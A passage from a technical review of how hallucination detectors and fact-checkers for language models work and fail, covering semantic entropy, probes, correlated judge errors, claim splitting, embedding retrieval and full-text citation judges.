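| DeepSeek V3.2 | high | 10.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.2% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 53% |

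Gemini's error rate may be low partly because Gemini helped write the questions. More importantly, the last column shows that in six of the eight rows, the model had answered both direct questions correctly in most of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist. A model might therefore state the threshold correctly when asked for it and still accept 175 in the middle of an answer. A poor score on a test like *ReFACT* does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. When Hu and colleagues supplied the profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4 per cent.

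### Asking the same question repeatedly

Some methods do not ask for a verdict but treat disagreement between a model's repeated answers as a warning. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with fresh samples, and semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning. If *p* is the share of samples in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

with the sum taken over all groups. Suppose a model gives the threshold for atrial high-rate episodes 15 times. If it says 170 eight times and 175 seven times, the entropy is about 0.69, and the variation correctly signals doubt. If it says 175 every time, the entropy is 0. It is also 0 if the model says 170 every time, so the score cannot tell the stable error from the stable truth.

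This method can do no better than guessing on errors that never vary. Such an error has an entropy of 0, so it ties with every correct answer that is equally stable and ranks as less suspicious than every correct answer that varies. If 80 per cent of the correct answers are perfectly stable, the AUROC is 0.40, because ties count as half.

Tan, Sun and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect* (May 2025). They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They then tested detectors on equal numbers of these errors and errors that varied. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a collection of science questions.

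| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

For all four models tested, semantic entropy was close to chance or below it at detecting self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. As Qwen2.5 and Llama models grew from about 1B to 70B parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

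Technical errors seem to be hard for these methods. On Scientist QA, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.58 and semantic entropy 0.53. In the first version of *ReFACT*, SelfCheckGPT reached only 0.54 with Gemma-3-27B, a result the later version omits. That test is also slightly unfair, because SelfCheckGPT is designed to detect uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer, and here people wrote the answers and another model altered them. Fresh samples might not mention the altered detail.

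### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier used to find signs of error in a model's internal activations. Researchers collect the activations for many answers they have already marked right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the mark. In principle, a probe can catch an error that the model repeats every time, if the model's internal state differs between when it is right and when it is wrong.

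The results of Tan and colleagues suggest that there is some difference. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on repeated errors, well above that of semantic entropy. A probe trained on trivia questions still reached 0.73 on the science questions.

Probes transfer less well between tasks that are less alike. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained several probes on RAGTruth, whose answers come from supplied documents, and tested them on SQuAD, another question-answering collection. Nearly all had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is chance. Even the good scores on RAGTruth are weak evidence that a probe can detect errors, because one of the dataset's three tasks, writing text from structured data, produces far more errors than the others. Flagging every answer to that task and no others gave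 an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, the leading detector.

The two experiments suggest that a probe can work on questions like those it was trained on, but that its score is of little use on other material. A developer who wanted a probe for cardiology would probably need many cardiology answers that experts had already checked.

On Scientist QA, the three methods based on internal states had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66. Hu and colleagues also tested MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a text supports a claim, and gave it the scientists' full profiles. It scored 0.81 in one setup and 0.99 in a contrastive one, which presumably compared the evidence for the two candidates. Hu and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven because the other methods had no profiles. MiniCheck also didn't have to find the profiles, which were the same ones the questions were based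 on. The result shows that these errors are easy to catch when the checker is given the right text.

### Asking a second model

A second model might catch an error that the first one always repeats, provided it does not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This small overlap is why adding a probe on a second model helped, raising the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap may be small partly because the larger model got more of the questions right.

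Multiple-choice tests give a much higher figure. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

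Such overlap makes a judge too lenient. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of the models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because a wrong answer counted as correct when both models gave it.

However, models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using other models to estimate how strongly each question draws models towards one wrong answer. It tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, including two sets of very hard scientific and academic questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike in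 structure and 0.09 for those least alike. Two models' errors are thus only a little more alike than the questions alone would lead us to expect. But this measure counts agreement on a tempting mistake that most models make as chance, and a second model checking the answer would still miss that mistake.

For current models, the most direct evidence comes from a different task: choosing the better of two replies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave 400 such pairs to GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, also in September 2026. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. If each is wrong 8 per cent of the time, then when one of them errs, the chance that another does too is

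0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

A second judge of this kind would therefore catch only about 40 per cent of the first one's mistakes.

Larger panels run into the same limit. The number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three models above, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 when they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Adding weaker models can make a panel more varied without making it better. When Hossain and colleagues combined their three models with three Geminis and five small open models, the panel was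 worth 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.4, but the accuracy of its majority vote was 0.915 instead of 0.933.

Neither of these panels judged technical answers, and some of the disagreement with the official labels may be legitimate. Kohli's labels are the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided. Answer keys for factual questions can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and the key marked it wrong. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

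The gap between 9.6 and 60 per cent probably has more to do with the question format than with the models. The 60 per cent figure covers only cases where both models were wrong, and a question with four options has only three wrong answers. An open question about a threshold has many, so two models are unlikely to garble the threshold into the same number. They are more likely to agree on a number they both learned from the same source. If the 175 does come from the 2020 guideline, a second model could easily have learned it too.

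## Splitting an answer into separate claims

Most retrieval-based checkers begin by having a language model rewrite the answer as a list of atomic claims. The model usually takes one sentence at a time and follows a prompt with a few worked examples. Splitting makes it easier to find evidence for each claim and to see which one is wrong. But a bad split can hide an error before the checker starts searching for evidence.

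Suppose an answer contains this paragraph:

> An implanted device can detect atrial high-rate episodes. Under the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline, an episode starts at 175 beats per minute.

The second sentence is false because the 2024 guideline sets the threshold at 170. How a checker splits the sentence determines whether it can detect this error.

| Split | Claim | Likely verdict |
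|---|---|---|
| Condition kept | Under the 2024 guideline, an atrial high-rate episode starts at 175 beats per minute | Refuted, if the search finds the guideline |
| Condition lost | A clinic follows the 2024 guideline | Unverifiable, because the claim does not name the clinic |
| Condition lost | An atrial high-rate episode starts at 175 beats per minute | Supported by articles that use the 2020 threshold |

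Without the condition, one claim can't be checked and the other is true under the 2020 guideline, so the error will go undetected even if the search and the verifier both work perfectly.

### How claims lose their context

Splitting a sentence into claims can change its meaning. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medical answers that a model wrote by expanding doctors' replies on the forum r/AskDocs. One sentence said that if a patient's tests were rare or uncommon, the doctors might recommend a specialist. FActScore's splitting method, which was tested on biographies, turned this into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and the doctors may recommend a specialist. The first two present a possibility as a fact, and the third omits the condition.

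Two annotators examined every claim from three of the answers. Their average counts show how much the splitting method matters, although the sample is very small.

| Splitting method | Claims | Valid claims | Claims missing a condition or modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 | 17 |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 | 4 |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 | 0 |

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps the words that specify a claim's time, place or other circumstances. However, it leaves out much of the answer, and a checker cannot catch errors in the omitted parts. It produced no claims for 44 of the 300 medical answers, and it skips advice by design. Skipping advice is a serious gap in medicine because treatment recommendations are advice, and misstated recommendations were common among the cardiology errors.

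Lost context can cause both missed errors and false alarms. In the *MedScore* experiments, the verifier tended to accept claims that were too general, because many documents seemed relevant to them. It also rejected many fragments that made no sense alone. When the same answers were checked against the same medical library, they scored 45 per cent with FActScore's claims, 63 per cent with MedScore's and 65 per cent with VeriScore's. A difference between two published scores may therefore come from the splitting method rather than the answers.

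Sometimes the error is in the link between two statements. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedSNIP* that a checker can miss a false "A because B" if it checks A and B separately and both are plausible. Similarly, a laboratory value means little when separated from its normal range.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) presents a test in which only the links between facts are wrong. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent before he and Amy break up, but the reordered version suggests that her outing with John provoked him. FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50 on these texts, which is chance. Three methods that check whole sentences scored 0.52 to 0.57. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind FActScore in this test, reached 0.64 when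 it judged the whole text at once. The order of events matters more in a story than in most technical answers, but an explanation of a disease or a laboratory procedure could go wrong in the same way.

### When added context changes the claim

A splitter can put missing context back, for example by replacing "it" with a name. If it adds the wrong context, though, it can turn a false claim into a true one. In the running example, adding "under the 2020 guideline" to the threshold of 175 would remove the error. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reports, from a reading of VeriScore's claims, that VeriScore sometimes added information that was not in the original text.

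Adding context to a claim can make it harder to verify, even when the context is correct, because the checker has to confirm the context too. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a claim about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. If the claim gives only her name, a checker might accept evidence about someone else called Ann Jansson. If it also gives her date of birth and club, the checker would need a document that confirms all these details, and few would. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose that a claim should identify its subject unambiguously but contain as little extra information as possible.

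To measure how often added detail makes a supported claim look unsupported, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. They had a model add context to the claims, then write evidence that supported the original claim but not one of the added details. With a strict prompt from SAFE, a search-based checker, 3.9 per cent of all claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 13.4 per cent with a looser prompt. The two researchers read these cases and judged the added context excessive in 44 per cent of them with the strict prompt and 73 per cent with the looser one. These potential false alarms made up about 1.7 and 9.7 per cent of all claims.

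### How one error disappears in a score

FActScore combines the verdicts in a simple proportion:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A model could get a high FActScore by making only a few safe claims. VeriScore therefore also rewards answers for saying enough. If an answer has C claims, of which S are supported, then

P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If no claim is supported, the score is 0. K is the number of supported claims needed for a full answer, and further claims do not raise R above 1. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers that different models gave in the same field. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. P and R are often called precision and recall, but they measure the answer, not the checker's ability to find errors.

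Suppose an answer about a drug makes 30 claims, and the only false one states a dangerously high dose. Even if the checker catches the error, the answer's FActScore is 29/30, or about 97 per cent. The table compares this answer with two correct ones, using K = 20.

| Answer | FActScore | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 claims true and supported | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29 claims supported, dose wrong | 0.97 | 0.98 |
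| All 30 claims true, but no evidence found for 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Both scores are higher for the dangerous answer than for a correct answer with three claims the checker could not confirm. VeriScore treats a claim as unsupported whether the evidence contradicts it or is inconclusive, so the score cannot distinguish a wrong dose from an obscure but correct detail. Adding harmless true statements would raise the dangerous answer's FActScore further.

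The list of verdicts still shows that the dose is marked as unsupported, but a developer or reader who relies on the score alone can miss the error.

### Errors in the most important claim

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on a large scale in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. To build a collection they call VITALERRORS, they had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then write two altered versions of each answer, one with the most important piece of information changed and one with it removed. In one altered answer, Geronimo is a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache.

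The changed information lowered the average FActScore by 6.0 percentage points for questions with a single answer, from 82.6 to 76.6 per cent, and by 4.8 points for open-ended questions, from 83.6 to 78.8 per cent. Removing the information changed the scores by less than 0.2 points.

Answers averaged about 22 claims for single-answer questions and 29 for open-ended ones, so the drops equal a loss of about 1.3 and 1.4 supported claims. This suggests that the checker often detected the planted error, and that averaging made it look minor. But these errors were probably easier to catch than most subtle ones. For example, the altered answer about Geronimo still contains the claim that he belonged to a band of the Apache.

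Wanner and colleagues propose giving more weight to important claims. They have a model label each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" for answering the question, without considering whether it is true. The simplest score is the share of vital claims that are supported. On single-answer questions, the planted errors lowered this score from 73 to 49 per cent, a much clearer signal. On open-ended questions, where many claims count as vital, it fell only from 83 to 75 per cent.

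Flagging any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim caught 90 per cent of the altered answers to single-answer questions, but it also flagged 45 per cent of the unaltered ones, so most flags would be false alarms if wrong answers were rare. The real precision might be higher, because some of the unaltered answers probably contained GPT-4o's own mistakes.

It is also unclear how to choose the weights. Wanner and colleagues tried reducing the weight steadily from the most to the least important claim, but consider the assumption behind this too strong for most cases. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives more weight to claims that appear in more of the reference answers from several strong models. *Beyond Precision* (2026) has a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 on how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic, then uses the ratings to decide which facts a complete answer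 should include.

None of these methods measures how much harm an error could do. A rare drug interaction may be marginal to the question and appear in few reference answers, but a mistake about it could be the most dangerous one in the text.

### How finely to split

No single claim size seems to be best. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) gave several verifiers claims containing different numbers of facts. A verifier based on Llama 3 was most confident when each claim contained one fact, while one based on the older model T5 was most confident with four.

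Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim in two. They rewarded it when splitting increased the verifier's confidence, measured as the gap between its probabilities of "true" and "false". On claims with two or four facts, confidence rose by an average of 0.07 compared with existing methods. On text from Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, accuracy also rose, by 0.12. On ChatGPT's text, accuracy rose little or not at all despite the gain in confidence. For claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the other methods.

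In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) rewarded their splitter for correct verdicts instead. The splitter also had to meet a checklist that included keeping all necessary qualifiers and adding nothing new. The table shows the average results on six sets of texts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts.

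| Splitting method | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 0.66 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 0.70 |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 0.66 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 0.72 |

The finest and the coarsest splits did worst. On long answers from Microsoft's chatbot, Lu and colleagues' method identified only 8 per cent of the unsupported answers, while the new splitter identified 50 per cent. But better splitting alone did not make the checker reliable on long texts. Every method had a balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.60 on that collection and the other one made up of whole answers, which is at best slightly better than guessing.

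Other methods keep related facts together. Iqbal and colleagues group claims into "snippets", such as a diagnosis with the findings behind it. In their collection of 276 medical answers, people grouped 5,755 atomic claims into 2,524 snippets. On this and two other medical collections, checking snippets detected false claims at least as well as checking atomic claims, with 24 to 73 per cent fewer calls to the verifier. Grouping helped most with chains of causes and conditions. The saving can disappear if grouping requires an expensive model. Grouping can also hide a false detail among true ones, so their rules keep unrelated facts about the same subject separate.

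TriQua, from Liu and colleagues, keeps claims small but attaches their context as separate qualifiers. A statement about France's population in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, becomes a core fact with two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. If only the year is wrong, the verifier can mark that qualifier wrong, and the statement still gets two points out of three. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores with the main model differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore.

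However, partial credit makes dilution worse. If an answer attributes the right threshold to the wrong guideline, TriQua gives it half the points, while a method that treats the statement as one claim gives it none.

### Checking whole sentences

Leaving sentences whole instead keeps their conditions and links intact, but the verifier may miss a false statement among several true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example about APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Two versions of a claim list the same two effects of APOE4 on nerve cells, but one adds that it delays the loss of a certain type of nerve cell, and the other that it causes the loss. The verifier accepted both versions when they were whole. After the split, it accepted "delays" and rejected "causes", which matched the paper's labels. Those labels may be reversed, since other research links APOE4 to the loss of these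 cells, but the changed word affected the verdict only after the split.

Stronger verifiers seem to need splitting less. Liu and colleagues tested two large Qwen3.5 models on difficult claims, many of them scientific or requiring several pieces of evidence. The larger model had an F1 of 0.862 without splitting, 0.859 with splitting by TriQua, and 0.836 with splitting by VeriScore. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.876, 0.835 and 0.825.

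Splitting did worse mainly because it led the verifier to reject more true claims. In this test, one rejected piece was enough to reject the whole claim. If a verifier wrongly and independently rejects 3 per cent of true pieces, it will reject a true claim with five pieces 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97⁵).

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *ElementCheck*. Their program maps the stated connections between things in a sentence, such as a person and a discovery. If the map is compact and in one piece, the verifier checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, it checks each connection separately, with the full sentence available, and searches again for those it could not settle. This method had the best average score across five groups of models and avoided many unnecessary checks. But the map measures only how complicated a sentence is, and a simple sentence can still contain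 a wrong number. *DeepFact* (2026), discussed under "Errors caught by experts, full-text search and calculation", also checks whole sentences.

The Qwen3.5 results come from a test that gave the verifier the evidence along with each claim. Liu and colleagues note that this setup favours leaving claims whole. When a verifier has to find its own evidence, a short, specific claim may lead it to a better passage than a long sentence would.

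## Searching for evidence on a technical claim

A checker can refute the threshold of 175 only if its search finds a text that gives 170. Some checkers search a fixed collection of documents with embeddings, and others send queries to a web search engine. A wrong number barely changes the results of an embedding search, which usually helps the checker because a query containing 175 can still find the text that gives 170. Web search covers far more documents but often returns too little of each page to check a technical detail.

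### How embedding search ranks text

An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, whereas BERTScore uses a separate vector for each token. The checker cuts its documents into passages and computes their vectors in advance. The claim itself can serve as the query. The same model turns it into a vector, and the program ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

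Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the claim has the vector (3, 4) and two passages have the vectors (4, 3) and (5, 0). The similarities are 24/25 = 0.96 and 15/25 = 0.60, so the first passage ranks higher. The same calculation applies to real vectors, which have hundreds of entries.

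A single vector has to represent both the topic of a text and the way its parts fit together. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) argue that these two jobs conflict. For a text to be close to other texts about *x* and to other texts about *y*, its vector e(*xy*) has to be roughly the sum of the vectors for *x* and *y*, scaled to length 1:

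e(*xy*) ≈ (e(*x*) + e(*y*)) / |e(*x*) + e(*y*)|

A sum is the same in any order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" end up close together. The argument comes from research on models that match images with text, and Ralev and colleagues do not prove it for text alone.

### What embeddings barely register

Experiments in *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) support this. A model wrote two versions of passages from encyclopaedia articles, scientific abstracts and other texts. One version was a faithful rewrite in different words, and the other was a near-copy with one fact changed, such as a number, a name, or which event caused which. In one near-copy of a physics abstract, the metal surface was changed from magnesium to beryllium. A small embedding model gave the near-copies an average similarity to the original of 0.99, compared with 0.83 for the faithful rewrites. It ranked the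 false version as more similar to the original in 99.58 per cent of 8,327 cases.

The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which lowered their scores. But even compared with the quarter of rewrites that grew least, the false near-copies were closer to the original by an average of 0.12.

Negation has a similarly small effect. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to "may be available" in a long sentence about grant funding produced a similarity of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Queries have the same problem. In *LOGICOL*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of queries, such as one for films set in both Libya and Tunisia and one for films set in Libya but not in Tunisia. No film fits both queries, yet documents' similarity scores for the two kinds of query had a correlation of 0.88,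 and the top 100 results overlapped substantially.

Despite these results, embeddings may still contain information about negation. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two but paraphrase it in mostly new words, so tests with natural examples mix up meaning and wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two. With natural examples, the reversal was closer to the original than the paraphrase was in all 180 comparisons across nine embedding setups. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best setups told them apart with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. These figures are imprecise because each task had only ten pairs of each kind. They suggest that good embeddings do register a reversal, but that differences in wording usually outweigh it.

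Numbers seem to be even harder. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models a question, such as who owns over 15 per cent of a company, and two answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. They averaged 51 per cent on three-digit whole numbers, like the thresholds in the running example. The best result for any model was 74 per cent, on numbers like 0.8. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on how alike they looked than on how close they were in value.

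Training can make embeddings more sensitive to such changes, but they then become worse at finding relevant text. When Ralev and colleagues added sentences with reversed meanings to the training data, three small models scored 8 to 9 per cent lower on a standard set of search tests, and a larger one scored 40 per cent lower. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) trained one model on negated queries for 20 rounds. Between the first round and the last, its accuracy on negation rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while its score on ordinary searches fell from 0.35 to 0.06.

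A better solution is to leave fine distinctions to a step after the initial search. Petcu and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of queries and documents that differed in a negation. Most models that compute one vector per text did poorly, while nearly all cross-encoders, which process the query and the document together, did well. A cross-encoder is too slow to run on a large collection, but it can re-sort the few passages that a faster search has found. A verifier also processes the claim and the passage together, so it can detect a negation that the search missed.

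### Why a wrong term is harder to check than a wrong number

The claim with 175 has almost the same vector as the correct claim with 170, so both retrieve almost the same passages. This helps the checker, because a search using the wrong claim can find the footnote with the right threshold about as easily. An exact-word search would favour documents containing "175", including the 2020 guideline and the article that wrongly attributes this figure to the 2024 edition.

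A swapped term can change the topic of the search. If a claim attributes a property of magnesium to beryllium, the search will tend to return texts about beryllium, which may be correct and still not show that the claim is wrong. The table shows how each kind of error would probably affect a search.

| Error in the claim | What the search probably finds | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| 175 instead of 170 | The definition of an atrial high-rate episode | Compare the two numbers |
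| "Is not recommended" instead of "is recommended" | The right recommendation | Notice the negation |
| Drug A raises the level of drug B, instead of the reverse | The right drug interaction | Notice the direction |
| Beryllium instead of magnesium | True statements about beryllium | Find no evidence, or accept a similar statement about beryllium |

If the collection has a sentence almost identical to the claim, the search may find it despite the swapped term, as the similarity of 0.99 in Adeola's near-copies suggests. But a chatbot's claim seldom matches a document so closely. Invented terms, such as "stabilitylines" in *ReFACT*, may also be less likely to lead the search to the wrong documents, because there is no literature on them. The experiments above compare pairs of texts or test negated queries, so they do not show how often a swapped term leads a checker to the wrong documents.

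Insensitivity to numbers is a problem when a collection contains several similar passages. If it holds both editions of the guideline, the similarity score barely favors the one with 170. A checker that keeps only five passages could also miss the right one if definitions of related conditions rank above it. Choosing suitable passage sizes and filters, discussed in the next section, can reduce this risk.

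### Why web snippets miss technical details

SAFE, a widely used checker, searches the web instead of a fixed collection. According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), it runs five rounds of search for each claim. In each round, a model writes a query based on the claim and any earlier results. The program sends the query to Google through a service called Serper, which returns snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result. After the last round, the model decides whether the snippets support the claim.

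Unlike embedding the claim once, writing a new query after each round lets the model adjust its search based on earlier results. If the first results are about the 2020 guideline, the model can add "2024" to the next query. However, it never opens the pages it finds.

Fan and colleagues point out that the evidence for a technical claim may be in a table, figure, footnote or later section that the snippet leaves out. A precise definition may also need more context than a snippet provides. SAFE can then reject a true claim because the supporting passage is missing, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. For example, the threshold of 170 is in a footnote, so a snippet from the 2024 guideline might mention the episodes without the number, and a snippet from another article might give 175.

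One of their examples is a claim that leptoquarks, hypothetical particles that would link two families of known particles, could affect a certain rare particle decay. The claim cited a review article, but SAFE rejected it because the snippets described the article only in general terms. A checker with access to the full text found the relevant discussion and accepted the claim.

### A judge that reads the full text

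Fan and colleagues built that checker as the judge for HalluHard, a test of how often chatbots make claims that their sources do not support. It has 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three. The chatbots must cite a source for every factual claim.

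Except in programming, the judge extracts claims along with their citations and searches for each source. Each round returns five results, and the judge typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It stops when it has enough evidence, or after five rounds. The program then divides the documents into blocks and uses embeddings to select about 1,500 words for the judge to read. If this text is not enough to judge a claim, a model that can search the web by itself takes over.

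Even this judge therefore depends on embedding search within the documents. Deng and colleagues tested the embedding model it uses, which chose the right three-digit number only 51 per cent of the time. This weakness need not prevent the judge from catching a wrong number, as long as the right paragraph is among the 1,500 words.

The judge checks whether the source exists as cited and fully supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as ungrounded. In one example, a chatbot wrote that a test called SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time. This error is subtle, and the paper's title would not reveal it.

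For programming, the judge reads the whole answer and looks for packages, imports or functions that do not exist. For example, an answer may use a real Python function with an invented option for ignoring comments. One such mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong.

Fan and colleagues limited the cost by using 100 questions in each of the three other fields and checking up to five claims per answer. The table shows the percentage of ungrounded claims, or of wrong answers for programming, for some of the 17 setups they tested.

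| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

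The best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still averaged about 30 per cent. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Web search helped most in research and medicine. In law it helped Claude but not GPT-5.2, and in programming it helped GPT-5.2 but not Claude.

Search made citations much more accurate, but the cited sources still often did not fully support the claims. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong or non-existent reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent with search, while the share whose content the source did not fully support fell from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent. With search, therefore, at least 45 per cent of its claims cited a real source that did not fully support them. For Claude with search, the figure was at least 22 per cent.

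Fan and colleagues suggest that one reason is the format of scientific papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the chatbots could not open from the search results. Claude also cited more encyclopaedias and GPT more research papers, which may explain why Claude's claims had better support. A chatbot can therefore improve its score by choosing sources that are easier to read, without knowing more about the subject.

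Depending on the model, about 4 to 20 per cent of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question reappeared in later answers.

### How well the judge agrees with people

To check the judge, two postgraduates labelled about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took them around ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers first. The table shows how often each checker's verdicts matched the postgraduates' agreed labels.

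| Comparison | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Full-text judge with the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the annotators | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the annotators | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The full-text judge did better than SAFE at deciding whether a source supports a claim, but in a sample of this size the difference is only six or seven claims. About half of the cases that the judge got right and SAFE got wrong were due to missing context. In the rest, the two differed on how closely the claim's wording had to match the source. The comparison also has no kappa, so it is unclear how much of the agreement is due to chance.

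In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94 per cent of those about the source and 86 per cent of those about the content. The reviewer was asked to confirm or reject each verdict, which may have made agreement more likely.

Because the judge is strict, a claim it marks as ungrounded is not necessarily false. It rejected one reference for giving an article's last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected advice attributed to a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the book contained the advice but not the sample questions for students. Grounded claims can also be wrong. The medical questions come from guidelines published before 2023, so a chatbot could cite one of those guidelines accurately and still give outdated advice. The 30 per cent is therefore a rate of unsupported claims, and the rate of false claims could be higher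 or lower.

### Two checkers with different sources

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* how much the choice of sources matters. In their test, SciFactCheck, a model writes a 200-word paragraph about a scientific concept. There are 500 prompts in each of five fields, 2,500 in total: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. The arts and humanities concepts come from an online encyclopaedia of philosophy, and each of the others comes from a survey article, usually one with more than 100 citations.

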